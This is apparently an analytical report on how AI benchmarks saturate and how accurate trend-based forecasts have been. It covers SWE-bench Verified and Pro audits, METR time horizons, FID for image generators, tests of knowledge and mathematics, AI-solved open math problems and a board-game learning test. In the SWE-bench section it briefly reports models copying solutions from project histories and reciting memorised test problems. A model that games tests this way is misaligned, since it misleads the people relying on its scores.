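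Benchmarks with multiple-choice and similar formats were no more saturated than those with open-ended questions. English benchmarks looked more saturated than multilingual ones, but they were also 16 months older on average. Secret test questions made no clear difference, though only four of the benchmarks had them, so a real benefit could easily have gone unnoticed. Benchmarks written by experts seemed to take longer to saturate than others of similar age.

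### SWE-bench Verified

The original SWE-bench, from 2023, took real problem reports from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a report and the code as it stood before a programmer fixed the problem, and has to write its own fix. It passes if its fix satisfies the hidden tests that came with the programmer's fix. Some of those tests rejected good fixes, so in 2024 OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 problems, with three people on each, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

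The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in the six months to February 2026. OpenAI investigated the benchmark and reported its findings in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). At least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that the company's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and 59.4 per cent of the problems had serious faults. In 35.5 per cent, the tests required details missing from the problem description. For example, one set of tests required a function named *get_annotation*, so a model that solved the problem under any other name would fail. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for features that nobody had asked the model to add.

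OpenAI also found that all the leading models it tested could recite parts of some problems or their solutions, which must have been in their training data. It concluded that higher scores no longer reflected better programming, so it stopped reporting scores and recommended that others switch to SWE-bench Pro.

About 82 of the 500 problems were faulty. If no model could solve them, the highest possible score would be about 84 per cent, and a best score of 80.9 per cent would be close to that limit. But less than two months later, Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9 per cent. It failed only about 30 problems, so it must have passed at least 50 of the faulty ones. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5 to 10 per cent of the problems had errors, which gives a ceiling of 90 to 95 per cent, much closer to what happened.

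The improvement may have come from remembered solutions. To check, Anthropic had another model compare each repair with the original and estimate the probability of memorisation. At a setting that removed 8 to 15 per cent of each test, leaving out the suspicious problems narrowed the lead over Claude Opus 4.6 by at most 3.5 points. The method is approximate, and Anthropic was testing its own model, but large gains on other tests also suggest that most of the improvement was real. The earlier plateau was therefore probably a poor guide to later progress.

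The size of the improvement is much harder to determine. A commenter on *Claude Mythos System Card Preview* converted the two models' scores into time horizons and got 6 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and 34.4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. The commenter had never published the method, because without a known ceiling the answer could be almost anything. On a logistic scale, the step from 80.8 to 93.9 per cent is 1.3 units if the ceiling is 100 per cent, 2.7 if it is 95, and 5 if it is 94.

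Small differences below the ceiling were also hard to interpret. In an independent run of SWE-bench in February 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 finished about one point ahead of its successor, Claude Opus 4.6 (Willison, 2026, *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*). A gap of that size is well within sampling error.

SWE-bench Pro did not last long as a replacement. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on its 731 public problems rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. An audit then found 200 faulty problems by one method and 249 by another, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already removed SWE-bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects'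 histories.

OpenAI estimates that about 30 per cent of the problems are broken, yet models score well above 70 per cent. Some faults make a problem easier. The engineers found that 9.4 per cent of the problems had tests loose enough to let an incomplete repair pass. The error rate therefore doesn't directly determine the highest possible score, because faults can raise scores as well as lower them.

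### The upper limit of METR's tasks

Unlike a percentage score, a time horizon has no maximum, so when METR's measurements saturate, the estimates can keep rising while the uncertainty around them grows. Lee reports that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours around an estimate of 12. The uncertainty is greater on the high side, since the upper end is 5.5 times the estimate and the estimate is 2.4 times the lower end.

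The interval is lopsided because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the collection. To estimate a 50 per cent horizon precisely, METR needs many tasks that the model usually fails as well as tasks it usually solves. Suppose the collection has ten tasks of about 16 hours and none longer, and the curve has a slope of 0.6 per doubling. A model that solves five of the ten has a horizon of about 16 hours. Solving six raises it to about 26 hours, and solving seven to about 43. METR's curve also uses shorter tasks, but its actual estimate was nearly as sensitive. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing one task could have changed Claude Opus 4.6's horizon, then estimated at 14.5 hours, to 8 or 20.

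METR already knew about the problem when it published its result for Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025. In a statement quoted in *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins*, it explained that the top of the interval probably didn't reflect the model's real ability. There were too few long tasks to rule out such a high value. With the larger January collection, the top of the interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. Claude Opus 4.6 came out within weeks, and METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers the period to February, calls even the new collection "nearly saturated".

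Claude Opus 4.6's estimate was twice that of the previous leader, GPT-5.2, released two months earlier. Lee pointed out that nobody could tell whether this acceleration was real or a statistical accident. METR's longer tasks of November 2026 were a better test. They gave a doubling time of about 3.6 months, which supports the view that growth had been fast, but not a doubling every two months.

### What can be done about it

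The obvious remedy is to write harder questions. In the logistic model with a slope of 1, the information that a question gives about a model's ability is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of a correct answer. A question that the model has a 50 per cent chance of answering correctly therefore gives about five times as much information as one with a 95 per cent chance. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) builds a formal model on the same idea. Only questions near the frontier separate the best systems, and fewer people can write them as the frontier rises.

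Esposito and Zhang assume in their model that the cost of replacing saturated benchmarks rises faster and faster, and they support this with pay data from micro1, a company that supplies expert labour. They conclude that private companies will spend too little on replacements because everyone benefits from a good test.

METR's experience suggests that time is a bigger obstacle than money. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000. At that rate, thirty such tasks with three people on each would cost about $720,000, a small sum for the AI industry. But few experienced programmers can leave their jobs for a month, and models keep improving while they work. A METR employee, replying to the post *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, mentioned MirrorCode, a collection of long tasks that METR made with Epoch AI. Models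 had partly saturated it before it was finished.

Another reply to the same post predicts that long tasks will become exponentially harder to make while measuring less of what matters, because most work that takes people more than 16 hours isn't self-contained. The November collection shows that METR could still extend its range to at least 27 hours, but not that the same approach will work for month-long tasks.

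Scales that join several tests, such as the ECI, deal with much of the problem because harder tests take over as easier ones saturate. But the ECI's formula assumes that every test has a ceiling of 100 per cent, so faulty questions in an old test will make the best models look less able than they are.

A saturated test can still provide information beyond the score. On BrowseComp, which tests the ability to find obscure facts online, Claude Mythos Preview scored only 3 points higher than Claude Opus 4.6 but used about a fifth as many tokens. Researchers at LASR Labs and other institutions extended this idea in *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (October 2026), which asked whether the full record of how a model solves easy problems can predict how well it will do on hard ones.

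They sorted models by half-year of release and treated a problem as saturated if the three best models of one half-year had all solved it. They then kept only the correct solutions that the next half-year's models gave to those problems, so that the solutions could not be ranked by score. A language model compared these solutions in pairs with the earlier models' solutions and judged which showed more ability. The researchers converted the judgements into an estimate of each new model's ability and checked the estimate against that model's results on the harder problems.

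Across 16 models, the method's average squared error was 0.26, compared with 1.37 for a baseline that used only the saturated scores. But the baseline was easy to beat. Every new model had a perfect score, so the baseline gave each one the average ability of the previous half-year's models, in effect assuming no progress. The method's advantage was statistically clear in programming and cybersecurity but not in mathematics or science. The method also beat the baseline on all six closed models the researchers tried, including Claude Fable 5, although companies usually hide such models' reasoning.

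The method worked badly when the way models solve problems changed. In mathematics, judgements based on models from late 2024 underestimated the measured ability of the first reasoning models of early 2025 by 2.1 to 3.0 units. The average squared error was 6.20 for these models and 0.24 for ordinary models released at the same time. Hiding the reasoning from the judge reduced the error by only about half. Over the longer record in mathematics and science, the method failed to beat the baseline in four of ten half-year periods. It therefore seems useful for tracking familiar kinds of models between new benchmarks, but it would have missed most of the largest recent jump in mathematical ability.

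## What do the scores of generative models since 2014 show?

Generative models, such as language models and image generators, produce new text, images or other data that resemble the examples they learned from. The standard measure of image generators' quality became nearly useless about seven years after it was invented.

### Image quality

In *Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014), Ian Goodfellow and colleagues trained two neural networks against each other. The generator turned random numbers into images, and the other network classified images as real or generated. As the second network got better at spotting fakes, the generator had to make better ones. The first results were small, blurry digits and faces, but by the end of 2018 such networks could produce large portraits that passed for photographs.

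A researcher who shows off a few good samples may have thrown away a thousand bad ones, so the field needed a number. In 2017 Martin Heusel and colleagues proposed the Fréchet Inception distance (FID). It uses Inception, a network trained to recognise objects in photographs, to turn each image into 2,048 numbers called features. The distance compares the features of many real images (r) with those of many generated ones (g):

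FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_rΣ_g)^½)

Here μ is the average of the features, Σ is their covariance (how much they vary, separately and together), and Tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. Lower scores are better. With a single feature, the formula is the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. If real images have an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 3, a generator with an average of 11 and a standard deviation of 1 scores 1 + 4 = 5. A generator that makes the same picture every time, with a feature value of exactly 10, scores 0 + 9 = 9. A lack of variety therefore worsens the score, as do poor pictures.

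The table gives scores for images of 256 by 256 pixels, compared with ImageNet's photographs.

| Images | Year | Type of model | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigGAN-deep | 2018 | adversarial | 6.95 |
| ADM | 2021 | diffusion | 3.94 |
| DiT-XL/2 | 2022 | diffusion | 2.27 |
| Real photographs not used in training | – | – | 1.78 |
| VAR | 2024 | autoregressive | 1.73 |

A diffusion model learns to remove noise that researchers have added to images. It then makes a new image by starting from pure noise and removing the noise in many steps. Diffusion models overtook adversarial networks on this measure in 2021, and by 2024 a third kind of model had a better score than real photographs. That score means its pictures matched the averages and covariances of Inception's features slightly more closely than a fresh sample of photographs does, not that they looked more real.

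FID has other faults. In 2022 Tuomas Kynkäänniemi and colleagues lowered a generator's FID considerably, without improving the pictures, by selecting images so that the mix of objects Inception recognised matched the real set. In 2023 Stability AI found that people preferred its new generator, SDXL, to its predecessors, although SDXL had a worse FID. FID also doesn't measure whether a picture shows what the user asked for. In many comparisons, people now choose between two pictures made from the same request, which ranks the models but doesn't show how much more useful one is than another.

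### Tests of knowledge, mathematics and code

Language models have been scored on many tests, and the next table covers eight well-known ones. MATH contains competition problems for school students, and ARC-AGI contains visual puzzles designed to be easy for people and hard for machines. The last column gives the gain on the logistic scale used earlier, from the launch score to the first score of at least 80 per cent (for Humanity's Last Exam, to the latest score).

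| Test | Launched | Best score at launch | High score since | Months to reach 80% | Logistic gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | Nov 2019 | about 20% (2020 contest) | 96.0% (Feb 2026) | 61 | 0.7 |
| MMLU | Sep 2020 | 43.9% | 91.8% (Dec 2024) | 30 | 0.8 |
| MATH | Mar 2021 | 6.9% | 97.3% (Jan 2025, 500 problems) | 42 | 1.2 |
| HumanEval | Jul 2021 | 28.8% | 93.7% (Oct 2024) | 32 | 1.0 |
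| GPQA Diamond | Nov 2023 | 39% | 95.5% (Sep 2026) | 13 | 2.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Aug 2024 | 33.2% | 95.5% (Jun 2026) | 15 | 1.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Jan 2025 | 8% | 74.2% (Nov 2026) | not yet, after 22 | 1.9 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Mar 2025 | under 5% | 84.6% (Feb 2026) | 11 | over 5 |

Most of these scores come from the companies that built the models. Epoch AI compared developers' own GPQA scores from 2023 to 2025 with its independent runs and found that most agreed closely, so the source matters less than it might. Small differences are still not meaningful, as an OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points, depending on the exact version of the model, the software around it and the run.

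Differences in test conditions affect the scores more than noise does. The first score above 80 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 came from a version of o3 that made about a thousand attempts at each puzzle. The 74.2 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam is Anthropic's figure for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools such as web search, whereas the 8 per cent in the benchmark's own paper was for a model without them. (Lee's higher starting figure of 13.4 per cent probably counts a model released about a week later.) For September's Claude Fable 5.1, Vellum gives 60.9 per cent without tools and 65.0 with them. So most of the rise since launch is real improvement, and tools account for a few points of it.

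Refusals can also lower a score. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that in an independent run of Humanity's Last Exam, Claude Fable 5 scored 53 per cent and declined to answer 9 per cent of the questions. If the refusals were counted as wrong, it got about 58 per cent of the other questions right, close to the 57.8 per cent Anthropic had published.

Vals AI stopped testing new models on GPQA Diamond because scores had saturated. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the top score, 95.45 per cent, or 189 of 198 questions. LabIndex gives expert accuracy as 81.3 per cent and cites an estimate that about 8 per cent of the questions, or about 16, may be invalid. If so, the top model gave the expected answer to at least seven of those 16, since it missed only nine questions in total. As on SWE-bench Verified, the estimated error rate did not set an upper limit on scores.

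### Whether tests saturate faster than they used to

Scores on the first four tests in the table took two and a half to five years to reach 80 per cent. Scores on GPQA Diamond, SWE-bench Verified and ARC-AGI-2 took 11 to 15 months. Sarma and colleagues likewise say that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release.

A test can also saturate quickly because it was easy or because models started high, so it is best to compare tests of similar kinds. HumanEval consists of short functions that a working programmer would find simple, while SWE-bench Verified requires repairs to large programs. SWE-bench Verified was meant to be much harder, but it started at a similar score and took half as long to saturate. MATH and Humanity's Last Exam both started below 10 per cent. After 22 months the best score was about 50 per cent on MATH and 74 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, which specialists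 wrote to be too hard for the models of the day. The contrast is sharpest between the two versions of ARC-AGI. In the spring of 2025, Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* described the leading models as almost completely incapable of solving ARC-AGI-2 puzzles that people can often solve in minutes. Within a year, a model had solved more than four-fifths of them.

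The logistic column allows for different starting points and points the same way, with gains of about one unit a year on the older tests and two or more on most of the newer ones. It doesn't allow for slope, so the comparison is rough. (Allowing for lucky guesses would raise the rates for the two multiple-choice tests, MMLU and GPQA, by about a quarter each.)

Two things probably exaggerate the speed-up. Companies now compete on a famous test from the week it appears, and they can train on similar problems. In 2019, by contrast, few people outside a small community were working on ARC-AGI. The table also includes only tests that became famous, and tests tend to become famous when scores on them move. Akhtar and colleagues' larger sample included many old benchmarks that had never saturated. The speed-up looks real for tests that the leading companies care about, but we can't assume it holds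 for an arbitrary new test.

### Problems with no answer key

Mathematics tests quickly became too easy for AI models. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, high-school mathematics was still a challenge for AI in mid-2024, but by the end of 2025 models were solving problems designed for top human experts. In 2025 models also reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. But Olympiad problems are puzzles with known answers, as Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) notes, so success on them didn't necessarily mean that AI would contribute to research. The next measure was how many previously unsolved problems AI could solve.

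Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* lists the first famous results, which came in the spring and summer of 2026. In May an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. In July Claude Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in higher dimensions, and soon afterwards OpenAI announced solutions to ten more major problems.

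On 6 October OpenAI published results on 372 open problems. By OpenAI's count, reported in *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), it fully solved 63 per cent of them and solved special cases of another 27 per cent. The release included a proof about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which govern how the prime numbers are spaced. It showed that a whole strip of the region where these zeros might have been contains none. Mathematicians had previously excluded only a narrowing sliver. Six weeks later Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which says that all these zeros lie on a single line. A computer checked every step of the proof in the language Lean, and *The Strange, Dark Tale* (Singal, 2026) quotes the organisations behind Lean as having "full confidence" in it.

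In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most discussed, 32 were solved in six months. That is more than were solved in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the average was below one a year and the highest total in any year was four.

A count of the open problems that models have solved measures something a test score can't. A model can't have memorised an answer that nobody knew. People have already tried and failed to solve these problems, so we don't have to rely on a test designer's guess about what will be hard. And when a computer checks the proof, a lucky guess at the answer earns no credit.

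Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade, according to djbinder. These figures don't support the sceptical suggestion that AI was solving famous problems that happened to suit it, perhaps because it could search for counterexamples. The Riemann hypothesis is even harder to dismiss as a problem that happened to suit AI. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who observes that people had named it in advance, more often than any other problem, as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI.

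Counts of solved problems usually lack a denominator. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, so 372 results make a success rate of about 9 per cent, or 6 per cent if only full solutions count. A test score of 9 per cent would be about the same as the best score on Humanity's Last Exam at its launch. Users need the rate to know how often to expect success, but mathematicians can learn from the count what has changed in their field, because one proof of the Riemann hypothesis is enough even if a thousand attempts failed. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) criticises OpenAI for not publishing which problems its model failed to solve, so nobody can tell what kind of problem it still can't solve.

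Until recently, AI systems also solved only a small share of the problems on fixed lists. By August 2026, according to a comment at Understanding AI, they had solved 3 of the 50 problems in FrontierMath: Open Problems, a benchmark of unsolved questions, and those three were among the less interesting. Backlist quotes a research team whose agent resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems (2.5 per cent) and proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences (9 per cent). The problems differ too much in difficulty for an average to be meaningful.

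A count of solved problems also lacks a benchmark's rules about effort. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's model used about three hours' worth of computing per solution, mostly with one standard prompt, so a more determined attempt might have solved more. The count also includes the contribution of whoever steered the model, as Alpöge steered Claude before it overtook him.

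Solutions also differ in value. Over the Thanksgiving weekend, a website that lets people lend their AI subscriptions to work on open problems reported 2,616 solved, seven times OpenAI's total. Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend* explains that many came from the same encyclopedia of number sequences, and that some were valid proofs of wrongly stated problems. Even before AI, the counts had to be interpreted carefully. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 Erdős problems changed from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025, but people had solved some of them years earlier without anyone updating the list.

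Ranking the problems helps if the ranking is sensible. OpenAI's release dealt with 90 of a "top 500", but ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) bases that list on language models' judgements of importance. djbinder's ranking by mentions in papers is less circular, though it measures fame, which is only loosely related to difficulty. That ranking is still very useful for tracking progress because it applies the same rule to 1992 and 2026.

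The supply of good open problems is also limited. The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted by Willison (2026), warns that AI is mining them "in a non-renewable fashion". If AI solves a third of the 100 most discussed problems every six months, the rate of new solutions must fall within a couple of years, however capable the models become. That would be a different kind of saturation, because the remaining problems would be the hardest ones and those that few people care about solving.

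### Learning from experience

While models were improving this fast at mathematics, they seemed to have made no progress at learning from practice. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) introduced a test of this in July. Models repeatedly play the opening part of Earthborne Rangers, a card-based game about exploring a wilderness, and they have the rulebook and can keep notes between games. Epoch AI chose the game because it is obscure enough that models are unlikely to have learned it in training, and because it needs little spatial reasoning, which might otherwise explain a bad result.

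Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not improve over 30 games. An experienced human player achieved 20 of the 21 objectives, and all three models stayed far below that. Newer models scored somewhat better than models from a year earlier, but only because they started higher.

The records of play show why. In this game, damage takes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out. An expert takes about 0.6 points of damage a round and so gets about 15 rounds a day. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 took 2.1 points a round and got fewer than 8 rounds, not much better than the 5.3 from random play. They also tried few of the possible decks, although most of their games were for practice and didn't count. A strategy guide written by an experienced player added only 2 to 3.5 objectives, so poor note-taking wasn't the whole problem.

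Scores stayed flat for about two months, until GPT-6 Astra scored above the median human in September, according to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, which lists the current results. At first the model got a perfect score on more than half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card. The best human player had found the same trick, but Epoch AI banned the card to measure learning in general.

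A high score alone doesn't prove learning, since a stronger model may just start higher. Epoch AI therefore compares a model's best score after eight practice games with its best score when it plays only two games in total. In July this difference was close to zero or negative. By October, in one setting, practice added five objectives to Claude Opus 5.5's best score and two to three to those of other leading models.

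These gains are modest and sensitive to the set-up. When a model's working memory fills up, it has to summarise what has happened so far. Changing the point at which this occurs moved GPT-5.5's score by 13 percentage points, or nearly three objectives, which is as much as most models gain from practice. An outside audit also concluded that the test may understate what models can do. Still, the claim that models don't learn from practice, which was fair in July, was wrong by October.

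Models improved similarly at other games. Epoch AI reports that a few months earlier, models could barely beat Slay the Spire, a computer card game. They now win more than 90 per cent of games at the easiest setting, but no more than 20 per cent at the hardest. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* found that Astra invented a compact notation to record objects, rules and unfinished plans while playing ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar small games. Better notes are also a plausible reason for the improvement at Earthborne Rangers, though nobody has isolated their effect.

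### One line for many abilities

In the summer of 2026 the best models scored about 95 per cent on SWE-bench Verified and GPQA Diamond and about 65 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam with tools. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports a best score of 56 per cent on MirrorCode, where models rebuild whole programs from scratch. The models achieved fewer than half the objectives in Earthborne Rangers. Rates of change also varied. In figures collected by R&D World (2026), Anthropic's best model gained 2.5 points on SWE-bench Pro between April and June, while its score for operating a computer fell from 85.4 to 85.0.

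A single trend line averages skills that improve at different rates. Suppose two skills start at zero, one improves by one unit a year and the other by three, and a job needs a level of three in both. The average reaches three after 18 months, but the slower skill takes three years, so the average underestimates the time needed by half.

The slower skill's own trend is the better guide, if it has one. Second Thoughts gives the example of someone in 2013, who could have predicted progress in speech recognition to 2015 fairly well by extending its trend, but could not have known that reading comprehension would take off after 2016. In July 2026, learning from practice was in the same position as reading comprehension had been. Its measured trend was flat, and extending it would have given the wrong answer within three months.

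## How accurate have trend-based forecasts been?

A single failed trend, such as the flat one in learning from practice, is weak evidence of how often trend-based forecasts are wrong. Estimating that requires many trends and enough years to see how each one turned out. AI has few such records, so older technologies are the best place to start.

### Costs of other technologies

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, collected yearly costs and production figures for 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, over periods of 10 to 39 years. They tested forecasting rules by hindcasting, which means fitting a rule to the data up to some past year, forecasting later costs, and comparing the forecasts with the actual costs.

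One of their six rules was a general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage every year. Another was Wright's law, from 1936, in which cost falls by a constant percentage every time total production to date doubles. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. A rule that combined the two fitted past data well, but its forecasts were so bad that the researchers dropped it from the comparison.

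The expected error grew quickly as forecasts extended further ahead. Nagy and colleagues used data up to 2009 to forecast that electricity from household solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a typical error range of 3 to 12 cents. For 2030 they forecast 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11. The top of the range was 4 times the bottom for 2020 and more than 25 times for 2030.

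Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how fast such errors should grow. They assumed that the logarithm of cost changes each year by a fixed average amount plus a random shock, and that later years do not undo the shocks. If a forecaster estimates the average from m years of changes and looks τ years ahead, the typical squared error is roughly proportional to

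τ + τ²/m

Forecast error comes from shocks that accumulate after the forecast and from error in the estimated rate, which is added again for each year ahead. With five years of history, the typical error is about 3.2 times a typical one-year shock when forecasting five years ahead, 5.5 times at ten years and 10 times at twenty. Fifteen years of history would reduce the ten-year figure to 4.1.

Farmer and Lafond tested this with more than 6,000 hindcasts. Squared errors grew with the length of the forecast much as expected, but they were about twice as large as the simple formula predicts because good and bad years tend to come in runs. Beyond eleven years, progress was slightly slower than forecast, though there is little data at that range.

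Technologies that improved faster were also less predictable. In logarithmic units, a typical year's shock was about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement. A rapid trend is therefore hard to extend precisely even though it is easy to see, which is a problem for forecasting AI.

The study somewhat overstates how accurate trend-based forecasts would be in practice. Farmer and Lafond left out 13 of their 66 technologies, including nuclear power, because costs had not clearly fallen over the whole record. A forecaster halfway through that record could not have known which ones to leave out. Experts did not necessarily do better on the excluded technologies. For several decades, their forecasts of nuclear costs in the United States were too low by a factor of about three.

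### Forecasts scored by method

Cost data suit trend extrapolation unusually well because cost has a clear unit and was recorded every year. In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, Mullins (2018) scored a much more varied set of 435 forecasts from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000. The forecasts were for at least ten years ahead and covered subjects from city populations to space technology. Mullins usually counted a forecast as a success if the event happened within 30 per cent of the forecast's length from the predicted date, so a ten-year forecast could be up to three years early or late.

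| Method | Forecasts | Success rate | Average error, for events that happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trend analysis | 80 | 48% | 5.4 years |
| Qualitative trend analysis | 37 | 41% | 7.3 years |
| Models | 109 | 38% | 5.0 years |
| Games and scenarios | 133 | 30% | 6.7 years |
| Expert opinion | 61 | 16% | 10.1 years |

Mullins estimates that random guesses would have succeeded 21 per cent of the time. The gap between quantitative trends and expert opinion would be far too large to be sampling noise if the forecasts were independent. They aren't, because nearly all the expert forecasts come from a single 1964 RAND study and the quantitative ones come from three documents. Those three had success rates of 68 per cent (NASA on space), 43 per cent (the United Nations on cities) and 20 per cent (the UN's food agency on farming), so the choice of document mattered about as much as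 the choice of method.

Mullins also concludes that every method beat guessing, but this doesn't follow from the test in the report. The test checked whether each method was significantly *worse* than guessing, and a method can pass it without being any better than guessing.

Forecasts of more than twenty years succeeded about as often as ten-year ones, 36 per cent against 34. The scoring rule allows a thirty-year forecast to miss by nine years, so this result does not necessarily contradict Farmer and Lafond. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013), an earlier study of technology forecasts alone, found that only two of nine attributes had a significant effect on accuracy, the method and the distance ahead. Fye and colleagues add that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, and quantitative methods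 at predicting when.

### Trends that nobody measured

Believing in exponential progress is different from extending a measured trend. Luu (2022), in *Futurist predictions*, checked the records of well-known futurists from a list on Wikipedia. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expects exponential or faster growth almost everywhere, has claimed that 86 per cent of his predictions came true, but Luu put the figure at 7 per cent. The physicist Michio Kaku, who also relied on exponential progress, was right 3 per cent of the time, and Patrick Dixon, who extended existing trends with less exaggeration, was right 10 per cent of the time.

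In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years it would rise by more than a year every year. It was actually rising by about 0.2 years annually in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and the rate was steady or slowing. He had good data for computer chips, but he added one very old point from before silicon chips, which bent the fitted curve upwards. Chip engineers at the time expected the speed gains from smaller transistors to run out. Luu thinks Kurzweil looked at the shape of the curve and ignored the mechanism behind it.

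Hit rates of this kind depend partly on how bold the predictions are. The economist Bryan Caplan scored 100 per cent, mostly by betting against other people's rash predictions. Luu also picked the more successful predictors from memory, which Luu admits is a source of bias. The blog Cold Takes judged the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke less harshly, and acknowledges that there is no clear standard for how accurate a futurist should be.

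The economist Robin Hanson erred in the other direction in 2012. He reported that AI researchers typically thought their own subfields had come 5 to 10 per cent of the way to human-level ability in the previous twenty years, with no sign of acceleration. At that rate, going all the way would take 200 to 400 years, which put human-level AI well over a century away.

Nobody can score that date yet, but the rate behind it can be checked. It implies that AI should have covered only 4 to 7 per cent of the distance to human level in the fourteen years since 2012. In those years AI systems learned to recognise photographs and write working programs. "Per cent of the way to human level" is vague enough that someone could still defend the figure, but it seems implausibly low.

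Hanson's calculation also assumed that progress would continue at a constant rate. If the 5 per cent had instead doubled every five years, it would have reached 100 per cent in about 22 years. Repeated measurements might distinguish these two cases in a way that an impression of how far the field has come can't.

### Forecasts of AI test scores

The first well-documented forecasting contest on AI benchmarks began in August 2021. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley whose group had created the MATH benchmark, paid for forecasts of the best scores on four tests in June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Forecasters on a platform called Hypermind earned money for accuracy. The best score on MATH at the time was 6.9 per cent.

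In *AI forecasting one year in*, Steinhardt (2022) compared the first round of forecasts with the results. The forecast for MATH in June 2022 was 12.7 per cent, and the actual score was 50.3 per cent. For MMLU, the forecast was 57.1 per cent, and the actual score was about 68 per cent. Both results were in the far tails of the forecasters' probability distributions. Progress was somewhat faster than forecast at recognising actions in videos and somewhat slower at classifying images altered to fool the model.

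The forecasters had expected scores on MATH to pass 50 per cent only in 2025, and Steinhardt had found even that forecast surprisingly high. By early 2025 the best score was 97 per cent, on a 500-problem subset. Samotsvety, a separate group with a strong record, had made a forecast for 2026, and the June 2022 score was already at its 75th percentile.

This was hardly a test of trend extrapolation, because MATH was five months old and had almost no trend to extend. The forecasters could have looked at how scores on other new tests had changed. A commenter on Steinhardt's post mentions LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, on which the best score rose from 7.3 to 49 per cent within a year of its introduction. That one case would have justified a much wider forecast range for MATH, though not a forecast of 50 per cent.

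Steinhardt then made his own forecasts for June 2023. The MATH result of 69.6 per cent fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th, both well within the range he expected (*AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt, 2023). The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did slightly better, while Hypermind's forecasters again missed badly on MMLU. Steinhardt notes that two questions are too few to establish anyone's skill, but by then forecasters had already seen scores rise steeply and could learn from that.

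The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 was larger and ran for longer. Its 169 participants were either specialists or "superforecasters", generalists with a record of accurate forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025.

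Superforecasters and specialists both underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk tournament* reports that scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, a test of reading long texts, were significantly higher than expected, and that the superforecasters underestimated them more. The biggest surprise was AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3 per cent chance of happening by 2025, and specialists had given it 8.6 per cent.

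The superforecasters were wrong partly because their information was out of date. Steinhardt found that in the first stage their 95th-percentile forecast for the 2024 MATH score was 55 per cent, apparently made without knowing that Google's Minerva model had just scored 50 per cent.

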